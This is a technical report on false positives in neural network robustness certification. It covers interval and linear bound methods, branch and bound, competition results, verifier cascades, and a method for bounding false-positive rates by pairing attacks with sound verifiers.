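# False positives in neural network robustness certification: how to measure them and whether they make verified models impractical

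## Robustness certificates, and what counts as a false positive

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter a neural network's answer. Interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) mentions a stop sign that a self-driving car can miss after minor vandalism, and malware that, after a small edit to its code, might evade a neural detector.

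Defences that only make such attacks harder have a poor record. Wong and Kolter (2018) remarked that other researchers had broken many of the defences at a recent leading conference before the review period ended. Their paper, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, sets out a method for certifying deep networks. A correct proof rules out a successful attack for the input and the size of change it covers. But the programs that search for proofs also fail on some safe inputs, and these failures are the false positives of robustness certification. An engineer who gets no certificate cannot tell from that alone whether the model is fragile or the proof method is too weak.

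### The radius and the margin

A classifier takes a list of numbers *x*, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Defining a small change to *x* requires a way to measure changes (a norm) and a limit on their size (the radius, written ε). A common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.1, all pixels can change at once, each becoming lighter or darker by up to 0.1. The ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line distance between two images.

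A robustness radius is hard to interpret without knowing its norm. Albarghouthi gives the example of adding a small white dot to the black background of a handwritten 7, which puts the new image at distance 1 from the original in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The all-black and all-white images, neither of which is a 7, are also within ℓ∞ distance 1 of the original, whereas only a few pixels can change drastically within ℓ2 distance 1.

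The property that most certificates concern is local robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state it for an input *x* whose correct class is *y*. Writing $f_j$ for the network's score for class *j*, it reads:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad \arg\max_j f_j(x') = y$$

In words, every input within ε of *x* gets the correct class. The property is local to one input and its surroundings, so a certificate for one picture of a 7 gives no information about the next picture. It is also a modest stand-in for correctness. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it takes to recognise a cat, but it is easy to write down the requirement that the answer stay the same when pixel values change slightly.

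The same property fits into a single number. Subtract the score of each wrong class from the score of the right one, keep the smallest difference, and then look for the allowed change that makes this difference smallest:

$$m^*(x) = \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \min_{i \ne y}\ \bigl( f_y(x') - f_i(x') \bigr)$$

This is the worst-case margin, and the input is robust exactly when this margin is positive. (At zero, two classes tie somewhere within the radius, and a tie counts as a failure.) An input that the network misclassifies without any perturbation is not robust either, because the unchanged *x* is one of the allowed *x′* and the margin there is negative.

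### Attacks and verifiers

Computing $m^*$ exactly is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow very quickly as networks get larger. People therefore compute lower and upper bounds on $m^*$.

An attack bounds $m^*$ from above. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard example, follows the model's gradient in search of an *x′* where the margin is as small as possible. The margin at the *x′* it finds, $\overline{m}$, cannot be lower than $m^*$, because $m^*$ is the true worst case. If $\overline{m}$ is zero or less, the network is not robust at that input, and anyone can confirm this by running it on *x′*. If $\overline{m}$ is positive, the network may still not be robust, because the search is heuristic and, as Kaulen and colleagues note, can miss harmful changes that exist.

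A verifier computes an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every output the network can produce within the radius and usually some that it cannot. For example, Wong and Kolter enclose the reachable outputs in a convex shape, over which the smallest margin is much easier to bound. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the larger set, it also scores highest on every output the network can produce. The verifier uses this set to compute a lower bound on $m^*$, written $\underline{m}$, and a positive $\underline{m}$ is a certificate.

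The check can prove robustness but cannot disprove it, as a small example from Albarghouthi shows. Suppose a network has two classes, the second is correct, and the verifier finds that the first score must lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.4. Then the second class always wins by at least 0.1. If the second interval is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the intervals overlap, the guaranteed margin is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, and the proof fails. This does not show that a harmful change exists, because the over-approximation allows a first score of 0.2 together with a second score of 0.15, a pair the network may never produce.

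Putting the attack and the verifier together gives

$$\underline{m}(x) \le m^*(x) \le \overline{m}(x)$$

and, with it, the possible outcomes for an input. It is certified if $\underline{m}$ is above zero, attacked if $\overline{m}$ is zero or below, and undecided if neither holds. An alarm is any input without a certificate, so it covers the attacked inputs and the undecided ones alike.

The field's annual competition sorts results in the same way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earned 10 points for proving a property or producing a valid counterexample, scored zero for a timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown", and lost 150 points for an incorrect result. This scoring reflects the field's priorities fairly well, since it treats a false positive as a missed opportunity and a wrong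 certificate as a far more serious error.

Under the rules, whether an input counts as "undecided" also depends on the time limit. The organisers capped the total time for each benchmark at six hours, or 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of 100. An input that is undecided after 3.6 minutes might well be settled after an hour.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any input is robust. Both terms come from the analysis of ordinary software. Urban and Miné (2021) point out in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that no tool can decide automatically, for every program, whether the program is correct. Some tools therefore need human help, and some handle only certain kinds of program. Others give up completeness, so they sometimes reject a correct program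 (a false alarm) or never finish. In this tradition, all of these tools must still be sound.

Complete verifiers exist for common types of neural network, which makes networks easier to verify in this respect than programs in general. Most of these verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately, with less over-approximation than bounding the whole problem at once. Given enough time, such a verifier produces no false positives. In 2021, Urban and Miné put the running time at several hours for networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons, compared with minutes at most for incomplete verifiers on networks of thousands. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but Kaulen and colleagues found in 2026 that they often still could not solve hard cases with reasonable computing resources. A complete verifier that reaches its time limit leaves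 the input undecided, just as an incomplete one does, so it can still produce false positives in practice.

Some certificates are only probabilistic. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer, produces certificates of this kind. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) distinguishes it from deterministic verification on this basis. Such a method has a small chance of issuing a wrong certificate, so it is not sound in the strict sense used here.

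### The four cells

Whether an input is robust is one question, and whether the verifier certifies it is another. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, cross the two, comparing the true worst-case margin with the verifier's bound on it. They subtract the right class from the wrong one, so that in their formulas a robust input has a margin below zero. With the signs turned round to match the definitions above, their scheme looks like this:

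| | Input is robust ($m^* > 0$) | Input is not robust ($m^* \le 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified ($\underline{m} > 0$) | Correct certificate | Wrong certificate (empty if the verifier is sound) |
| Alarm ($\underline{m} \le 0$) | False positive | Correct alarm |

The top right cell is empty because a sound verifier's bound never exceeds the true margin, so if the bound is above zero, the true margin is too. The bottom left cell need not be empty, because the true margin can be positive even when the bound is negative. A bound of −0.05 means only that the true margin is at least −0.05. It could be −0.02, in which case the input is not robust, or +1, in which case it is.

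Maleki and Adibi give an example of an input moving out of that cell. They took an image of a handwritten 8 and ran two versions of a verifier based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The versions differed only in how many constraints they imposed on the over-approximation. To certify the image, a verifier must show that the network scores the 8 above each of the nine other digits. The looser version guaranteed margins between 0.137 and 0.524 against eight of them, but its bound against the 2 was only −0.036, so it raised an alarm. The tighter version guaranteed a margin of at least 0.179 against all nine, which shows that the image was robust and the first alarm was a false positive.

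Establishing this required the second verifier. The looser version's output alone doesn't show which cell of the bottom row the image belongs in, and the same is true for any other undecided input. But when an attack on an input succeeds, the harmful change can be inspected, so the alarm is certainly correct.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) defines a "false alarm" as a reported violation that does not exist, but its worked example shows that the term differs from "false positive" as used here. The example is a tiny network with two inputs, whose output should never fall below −2.5. The verifier's first bound was negative, and it came with a candidate counterexample. When the candidate proved harmless on the real network, the procedure classed the result as a false alarm and split the problem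 into cases. After a second round of splitting, one of the cases yielded a genuine counterexample, which showed that the property had been false from the start. In the terms of the table, the first alarm was correct, and only the counterexample attached to it was spurious. Counting spurious counterexamples as false positives therefore overstates the number of false positives.

### Which result is the positive one

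Labeling the bottom left cell "false positive" is a convention, and Maleki and Adibi use the opposite one. They treat the certificate as the positive result, so they call a robust input without a certificate a false negative. They use "false positive" for a certificate issued to an input that is not robust, and they note that a sound verifier never issues one.

Wong and Kolter treat the alarm as the positive result. They write that their method has "zero false negatives", though it may flag some harmless inputs. Urban and Miné likewise describe incomplete verifiers of neural networks as sound but prone to false positives. Under this convention, false positives are the only mistake a sound verifier makes. If the certificate is the positive result instead, a sound verifier never produces false positives. Each convention is consistent, but a reader who moves between papers can confuse the two.

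People who analyze ordinary software haven't settled the matter either. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, explains in a set of slides that soundness only means that whatever an analysis claims is true. Soundness therefore rules out false positives if the claim is that a program contains a race (two parts of it interfering over the same memory), but false negatives if the claim is that a program is free of type errors. Practitioners' definitions contradict each other. In its secure-coding guidance, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University calls a tool sound when it gives no false alarms, while GrammaTech, a vendor of analysis tools, calls a tool sound when it finds every defect.

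This report treats an alarm as the positive result, so a false positive is an alarm on a robust input. Maleki and Adibi instead use the term for a wrong certificate. The report's usage is more common in static analysis, and it applies the term to the event that causes somebody trouble. In *Soundness and Completeness*, Meyer compares the problem to a bank that blocks a genuine card payment because the customer is abroad. According to the SEI guidance, too many false alarms soon lead people to ignore a tool's results altogether.

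Part of Wong and Kolter's aim was to detect inputs that an attacker had already altered, which affects what counts as a false positive. An unaltered photograph close to the boundary between two classes will set off their detector. That is a false positive for a detector but a correct alarm for a verifier, because a small change to the photograph could change the network's answer.

### Three meanings of "precision"

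"Precision" causes similar trouble, because three separate quantities go by that name.

In computer arithmetic, precision means the number of digits. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs on numbers with finitely many digits, and the two can disagree when a margin is close to zero. Urban and Miné observe that complete verifiers typically guarantee soundness only for exact numbers, whereas many incomplete ones also allow for rounding. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool might prove a property while another refuted it with an input just outside the permitted region. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. They put counterexamples whose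 outputs met it only to within 10⁻⁴ into a separate class, which earned points but could not be used against another tool's proof.

In static analysis, "precision" often means tightness, or how few impossible outputs the over-approximation includes. Urban and Miné use the word this way when they call one shape more precise than another because it adds fewer spurious points. "Tight" and "loose" are clearer words for this.

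The remaining meaning, from information retrieval, is the share of alarms that are correct. GrammaTech defines it as the probability that a reported result corresponds to a real defect. For robustness, it is the share of alarms that fall on non-robust inputs, which this report calls alarm precision.

A tighter verifier does not always have higher alarm precision, because alarm precision also depends on the model. For example, a strong model might be robust on 990 of 1,000 test images. A tight verifier that fails to certify 10 of those 990 raises 10 false alarms and 10 correct ones, so its alarm precision is 50%. If a weak model is robust on only 200 of the images, a loose verifier that fails to certify half of those 200 raises 100 false alarms and 800 correct ones, for an alarm precision of 89%. The loose verifier has higher alarm precision because the weak model is not robust on most of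 the images, so most alarms are correct.

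## Why a sound analysis fails on some safe inputs, and what tighter analysis recovers

A network with two neurons is enough to produce a false positive. Its input is a single number *x*, and each neuron applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. The right class scores ReLU(*x* + 1) + 0.5 and the wrong class scores ReLU(*x*), so the margin is

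$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$$

For the input *x* = 0 and a radius of 1, *x* can be anywhere between −1 and 1. As *x* goes from −1 to 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the margin rises from 0.5 to 1.5. From 0 to 1, both neurons' outputs rise together and the margin stays at 1.5. The margin never falls below 0.5, so the input is robust.

The simplest type of verifier computes a range for each neuron separately. ReLU(*x* + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, so the smallest margin that fits those ranges is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Since this is negative, the verifier raises an alarm. The alarm is a false positive, because a margin of −0.5 would require the first neuron to output 0, which happens only at *x* = −1, and the second to output 1, which happens only at *x* = 1. Both ranges are correct, but they don't reflect that the two neurons share an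 input.

The bound here is too low by 1. If the constant in the formula were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the true worst case would be 1.2 and the bound would be 0.2, so the verifier would certify the input. If the constant were −0.3, the input would not be robust and the alarm would be correct. A loose analysis therefore raises a false alarm only on robust inputs whose margin is no larger than the error in the bound.

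### Intervals, layer by layer

On a larger network, the same calculation is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights *W*, adds constants *b* and then usually applies ReLU. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre *c* and half-width *r*, the values before ReLU lie in a box with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |*W*| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Applying ReLU to both ends of each range, *c′* − *r′* and *c′* + *r′*, gives the box for the next layer. Kaulen and colleagues describe the method in this form.

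In the small network, the two neurons' output ranges have half-widths of 1 and 0.5. The last layer subtracts one output from the other, but using |*W*| adds their half-widths, which gives the margin a half-width of 1.5 instead of the true 0.5. Removing the signs keeps the method sound because the bound then covers the case where all the changes push in the worst direction at once. However, the bound doesn't account for changes that cancel, and in a deep network the excess can build up from layer to layer.

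The advantage of intervals is speed. Each layer needs one multiplication by *W* and one by |*W*|, so bounding the network takes about twice as much computation as running it.

### Linear bounds

A linear relaxation is tighter because it keeps *x* in the calculation. Suppose a neuron's value before ReLU, *z*, lies between *l* and *u*. If *l* is at least 0, ReLU changes nothing, and if *u* is at most 0, the output is always 0. Neurons of either kind are called stable, and they need no approximation. For an unstable neuron, whose range includes both negative and positive values, the output *a* satisfies

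$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

These inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (*l*, 0), (0, 0) and (*u*, *u*). The true outputs lie along its two lower edges, and the rest of the triangle is over-approximation.

In the small network, the first neuron is stable, because *x* + 1 never drops below 0. The second is unstable, with *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2. Substituting this into the margin gives

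$$m(x) \ge (x+1) - \frac{x+1}{2} + 0.5 = \frac{x}{2} + 1$$

The right-hand side is smallest at *x* = −1, where it equals 0.5. That is the true worst case, so the verifier certifies the input and the false positive disappears.

A linear-programming solver can combine the triangles of all the neurons and find the best bound they allow, but this is expensive on large networks. Wong and Kolter's method uses a reformulation of that linear program, and Maleki, Adibi and colleagues note that its cost still grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons. CROWN takes a shortcut. It chooses one line above and one line below each neuron's output, starts from the formula for the margin and works back towards the input. Wherever a neuron has a positive weight it substitutes the lower line, and wherever the weight is negative it substitutes the upper one. This leaves a linear function *w*·*x* +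 *d*, whose minimum over all changes of up to ε per pixel around an input *x*₀ has a simple formula:

$$w\cdot x_0 + d - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

For the small network, *w* = 1/2, *d* = 1, *x*₀ = 0 and ε = 1, which gives 0.5 again. CROWN also needs *l* and *u* for every hidden neuron, which it can compute by running the same backward procedure from each layer in turn. The amount of computation then grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. This is much more than interval analysis requires, but it is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

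The triangle fixes the upper line, but the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below ReLU. CROWN sets the slopes by a simple rule. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

### A larger radius, and splitting into cases

The slopes start to matter when the radius of the small example doubles, so that *x* runs from −2 to 2. The input is still robust, because both neurons output 0 when *x* is below −1 and the margin there is 0.5. But the interval bound falls to −1.5. The first neuron is now unstable too, and the upper line for the second becomes (*x* + 2)/2. With a slope of α for the first neuron's lower line, the linear bound is

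$$m(x) \ge \alpha(x+1) - \frac{x+2}{2} + 0.5 = \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(x+1)$$

A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, and a slope of 0 gives −1.5. The best slope, 1/2, makes the bound 0 for every *x*. That still isn't enough for a certificate, and solving the full linear program also gives 0.

Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 proves that the input is robust. When *x* is at most 0, ReLU(*x*) is 0 and ReLU(*x* + 1) cannot be negative, so the margin is at least 0.5. When *x* is at least 0, both neurons are active, so the margin is exactly (*x* + 1) − *x* + 0.5 = 1.5.

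| Lower bound on the margin | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intervals | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervals, split at *x* = 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds, best slope, split at *x* = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At radius 1, a single split is enough even for intervals, but at radius 2 they need a second split, at *x* = 1. A verifier can therefore use loose bounds and examine more cases, or spend more computation on tighter bounds and examine fewer.

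Branch and bound automates this process. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual version for networks with many inputs, which splits on neurons instead of on the input. It treats an unstable ReLU once as switched on and once as switched off. In each case that neuron becomes linear and needs no triangle. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound for each case, and attacks search for a harmful change. The procedure keeps splitting unsettled cases until every bound is positive, an attack succeeds or time runs out. With *k* unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases, although good bounds usually settle whole groups of them early.

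The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, works this way. According to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it computes CROWN-style bounds on a graphics processor and optimises the slopes. The β refers to a technique for including the condition behind each split, such as "this neuron is on", in the linear bound. The tool can also tighten the bound by adding further inequalities, called cutting planes. For smaller networks, it can use a mixed-integer solver, which handles the on/off choices directly.

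How loose the bounds are depends partly on how the network is written. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons, which leaves it exactly as robust but makes it harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues included 120 problems from this tool, some on original networks and some on rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN proved 96 of the properties, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 28.

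### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Finding even the sign of the worst-case margin is NP-hard, as De Palma and colleagues note. One way to see why is to encode 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃". One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe turns such problems into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. A problem with *v* variables and *c* clauses becomes a network with *v* inputs and *c* + 2*v* hidden neurons.

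The following construction uses that number of neurons. Let each input run from 0, for false, to 1, for true. For the clause above, add the neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - x_1 - (1-x_2) - x_3\bigr)$$

When all the inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The remaining neurons rule out inputs such as 0.5, which have no meaning in the puzzle. For each variable *x*, two neurons compute ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0.

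A method that could always settle such questions in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size) could therefore solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in the class NP, in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. If they are right, every sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time produces false positives on some networks.

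The result concerns the worst case and doesn't prove that verification needs exponential time or that a particular network will be hard to verify. α,β-CROWN and three other tools settled all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle.

### How many certificates tighter analysis recovers

The benefit of tighter analysis on trained image classifiers varies widely. The cleanest test of this benefit runs different verifiers on the same model. De Palma and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using MTL-IBP, a method that penalises both successful attacks and loose interval bounds. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies.

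At a radius of 2/255 (each colour value can move by up to two of its 255 steps), branch and bound raised certified accuracy from the 51.35% achieved by incomplete verification to 63.24%. That is a net gain of almost 1,200 of the 10,000 test images, all of them false positives under incomplete verification. At 8/255, branch and bound raised certified accuracy from 34.64% to 35.44%, a gain of only 80 images.

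Training explains part of the difference. De Palma and colleagues got the best balance between clean and certified accuracy at 8/255 when interval bounds made up about half of the training objective, compared with 1% or less at 2/255. A better verifier has less to recover on a model trained so heavily on interval bounds. They also note that branch and bound is less effective against larger changes, so there may be robust images at 8/255 that neither kind of analysis can certify.

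Kaulen and colleagues retrained models with MTL-IBP and three other methods, using settings from earlier papers. They checked each model with CROWN and measured its attack accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. Each model's true robust accuracy lies between its CROWN-certified accuracy and its attack accuracy.

| Radius | Training method | Clean accuracy | CROWN-certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
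|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.34% | 32.33% | 38.06% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 51.67% | 34.47% | 38.77% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.04% | 33.63% | 36.93% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.83% | 33.13% | 35.68% |

SABR, like MTL-IBP, combines attacks with interval bounds, while IBP and CROWN-IBP train on the bounds without attacks. At 2/255, the gap between the last two columns is about 18 percentage points for the models trained with attacks and about 4 for the others. At 8/255, no gap exceeds 6 points. These gaps are only upper limits on the share of false positives.

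False positives can also make the less robust of two models look better. At 2/255, CROWN alone certifies 53.21% of images for the IBP model and 50.09% for the MTL-IBP model. But the attack shows that the IBP model is robust on at most 57.50% of images, while branch and bound certified 63.24% for De Palma and colleagues' original MTL-IBP model, so MTL-IBP is probably the more robust method.

Kaulen and colleagues tested how closely CROWN and complete verification agree when ranking the best MTL-IBP models from their own search for good training settings. At 8/255, the rank correlation over 12 models was 0.98, where 1 means identical order. At 2/255, it was only 0.33 over ten models. All ten were strong candidates that differed little from one another, which makes a low correlation more likely, so agreement might well be better over a wider range of models.

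The competition results show that the benefit also depends on the task. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting added almost nothing. On ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. Those networks have only five inputs and 300 neurons each, but the bounds are loose because the properties cover wide ranges of flight situations instead of small changes to a single input point.

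Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and SuperSimple proved 544. This gap overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple counted as a participant in only 17 benchmarks, against 24 for α,β-CROWN, and the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN could already solve. The runner-up, Vibecheck, proved 1,947. Its two developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so building a strong verifier no longer takes a specialised team years.

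### When two verifiers do better than the tighter one

Running the slowest verifier on every input wastes compute, because a faster one can certify some of them. Maleki and colleagues propose a cascade, which runs the fastest verifier first and tries a slower one only on inputs that are still uncertified. Since each verifier is sound, one certificate is enough, so the cascade certifies every input that at least one of its verifiers can certify.

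They tested this on networks with 500 hidden neurons that classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The cheap verifier was Wong and Kolter's linear method, and the expensive one used semidefinite programming. The semidefinite method starts from an exact description of ReLU,

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a\,(a - z) = 0$$

and then loosens it by treating each product of two variables as a new variable, subject to weaker conditions. This captures relations between neurons that separate triangles miss, but it is very slow. At a radius of 0.1, verifying one image took an average of 329 minutes on a six-core processor.

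The most striking result came from one network at a radius of 0.25, where the linear verifier certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite verifier 22%, and the cascade 36%. An attack succeeded on 58% of the images, so at most 42% could have been robust. The average time per image fell from 156 minutes for the semidefinite verifier alone to 72 minutes for the fastest version of the cascade.

The cascade certified 36% of the images, which is the sum of the two verifiers' separate rates of 14% and 22%, so the two seem to have certified completely different images. In theory, the cascade should have certified only the tighter verifier's 22%, because an over-approximation that lies entirely inside another certifies everything the larger one does. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge on some inputs, which left them without a certificate. They also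 point to a mismatch between training and verification, since a relaxation can be loose on a network trained with a different relaxation.

It is still surprising that they had no image in common, because the images a loose verifier can certify should be among the easiest. The certified accuracies in the paper's main results are all even percentages, which suggests a sample of about 50 images, so 14% may be only seven images. The gain nearly vanished at the smaller radii. The cascade certified 68% at a radius of 0.2, compared with 66% for the semidefinite verifier alone, and the two certified the same number at 0.15 and 0.1.

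Most of the time saving came from leaving out constraints that made little difference to the bound. Running the linear verifier first still left 86% of the images for the semidefinite one, so it only reduced the time from 156 minutes to the 134 that Maleki and colleagues report for the plain cascade. Leaving out constraints as well reduced it to 72 minutes. At a radius of 0.1, a reduced set of constraints certified 88% of images in 152 minutes each, while the full set took 329 minutes and certified no more. Removing the condition *a* ≥ 0 from the reduced set lowered the share to 42%, which shows that one well-chosen inequality can matter more than several others together.

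The cascade idea carries over to newer tools better than these running times do. SuperSimple tries an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues likewise ran their slower incomplete verifiers only on images that the faster ones had not settled.

### The cost of the hardest inputs

Even with the best current tools, a small share of inputs takes much of the computing time. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, left 2,994 of the 60,000 images unsettled. At 1,000 seconds each, those images alone account for about 830 hours. About 70% of them came from the two CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 2/255, and the tool timed out on 14% of the test set for the wider of these two models.

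The competition used 60 images from these models, chosen to include many hard ones. With about six minutes per image, α,β-CROWN certified 27 and found harmful changes for 11, which left 22 undecided. SuperSimple certified none of the 60.

Kaulen and colleagues measured how the time limit per image affects total verification time. For their best MTL-IBP models on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, complete verification took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the total fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but it is six- to sevenfold by their own figures. The MTL-IBP total appears to cover ten networks, or about 131 hours per network at the longer limit and 21 at the shorter one, on a high-end graphics processor.

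With the shorter limit, Kaulen and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusions about which training settings were best. But they certified fewer images, and they still recommend long limits for a paper's final figures. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, they needed about 250 seconds per image to identify the same settings.

Complete verification took longest where it could add the most certificates. For the MTL-IBP models, it averaged 47 seconds per image at 2/255 and 12 seconds at 8/255, where fast methods could already certify most of the images that any method could. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should train models that fast verifiers can handle instead of extending time limits further to gain a few more certificates.

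## Counting false positives by comparing certificates with attacks

Running an attack and a verifier on the same test set gives an upper limit on the number of false positives. If the attack succeeds on an input, the verifier's alarm is correct. If the attack fails, the input is undecided and the alarm may be false, so there are at most as many false positives as undecided inputs.

### The procedure

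The steps run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Choose the test inputs, the norm and the radius, and keep them fixed from then on.
2. Run the model on the unaltered inputs. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy. The inputs it gets wrong are not robust and need no further work.
3. Attack the remaining inputs, and confirm each harmful change by running the model on it.
4. Run the verifier on the inputs that survived the attack.
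5. Count the inputs that are left, which have neither a certificate nor a known harmful change.

The result is three numbers that add up to the size of the test set. *C* is the number of certified inputs, *A* is the number that the model misclassifies with or without an attack, and *U* is the number undecided.

Running attacks before the verifier saves time but doesn't change the counts, because a sound verifier never certifies an input that an attack can break. If an input has both a certificate and a confirmed harmful change, the verifier has a bug. Evaluators can pool results from several attacks and sound verifiers, since one successful attack or one certificate settles whether an input is robust.

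### From counts to rates

Let *F* be the number of false positives, which are undecided inputs that are robust. *F* is unknown but lies between 0 and *U*. All *C* certified inputs are robust and none of the *A* inputs are, so the number of robust inputs is *C* + *F*, which lies between *C* and *C* + *U*. Maleki and colleagues use the same range, expressed as shares of the test set.

There are *A* + *U* alarms, of which *F* are false. This gives both rates:

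$$\text{alarm precision} = \frac{A+U-F}{A+U}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{F}{C+F}$$

As *F* grows, alarm precision falls and the false-positive rate rises. Setting *F* to 0 and then to *U* therefore gives the limits:

$$\frac{A}{A+U} \le \text{alarm precision} \le 1, \qquad 0 \le \text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{U}{C+U}$$

Alarm precision is lowest and the false-positive rate is highest when every undecided input is robust. But undecided inputs can affect one rate far more than the other. Suppose that 9,800 of 10,000 inputs are misclassified or successfully attacked, 100 are certified and 100 are undecided. Alarm precision is then at least about 99%, while the false-positive rate could be as high as 50%.

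### An early example

Wong and Kolter published the figures needed for this comparison in 2018, for networks that are tiny by current standards. They used four datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), HAR (recordings of human activity) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). For each dataset, they trained one network in the ordinary way and another with their own method, which minimises a bound on the worst-case loss.

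The paper's "robust error bound" is the share of test inputs without a certificate, which is *A* + *U* as a percentage. Its PGD error includes the inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack, so it equals *A*. The last two columns below follow from the paper's figures but do not appear in it.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean error | PGD error | Robust error bound | Alarm precision, at least | False-positive rate, at most |
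|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% | 70.6% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| HAR, 0.05 | Robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% | 83.0% | 10.5% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% | 81.9% | 100% |
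| HAR, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% | 78.2% | 49.0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% | 83.4% | 100% |

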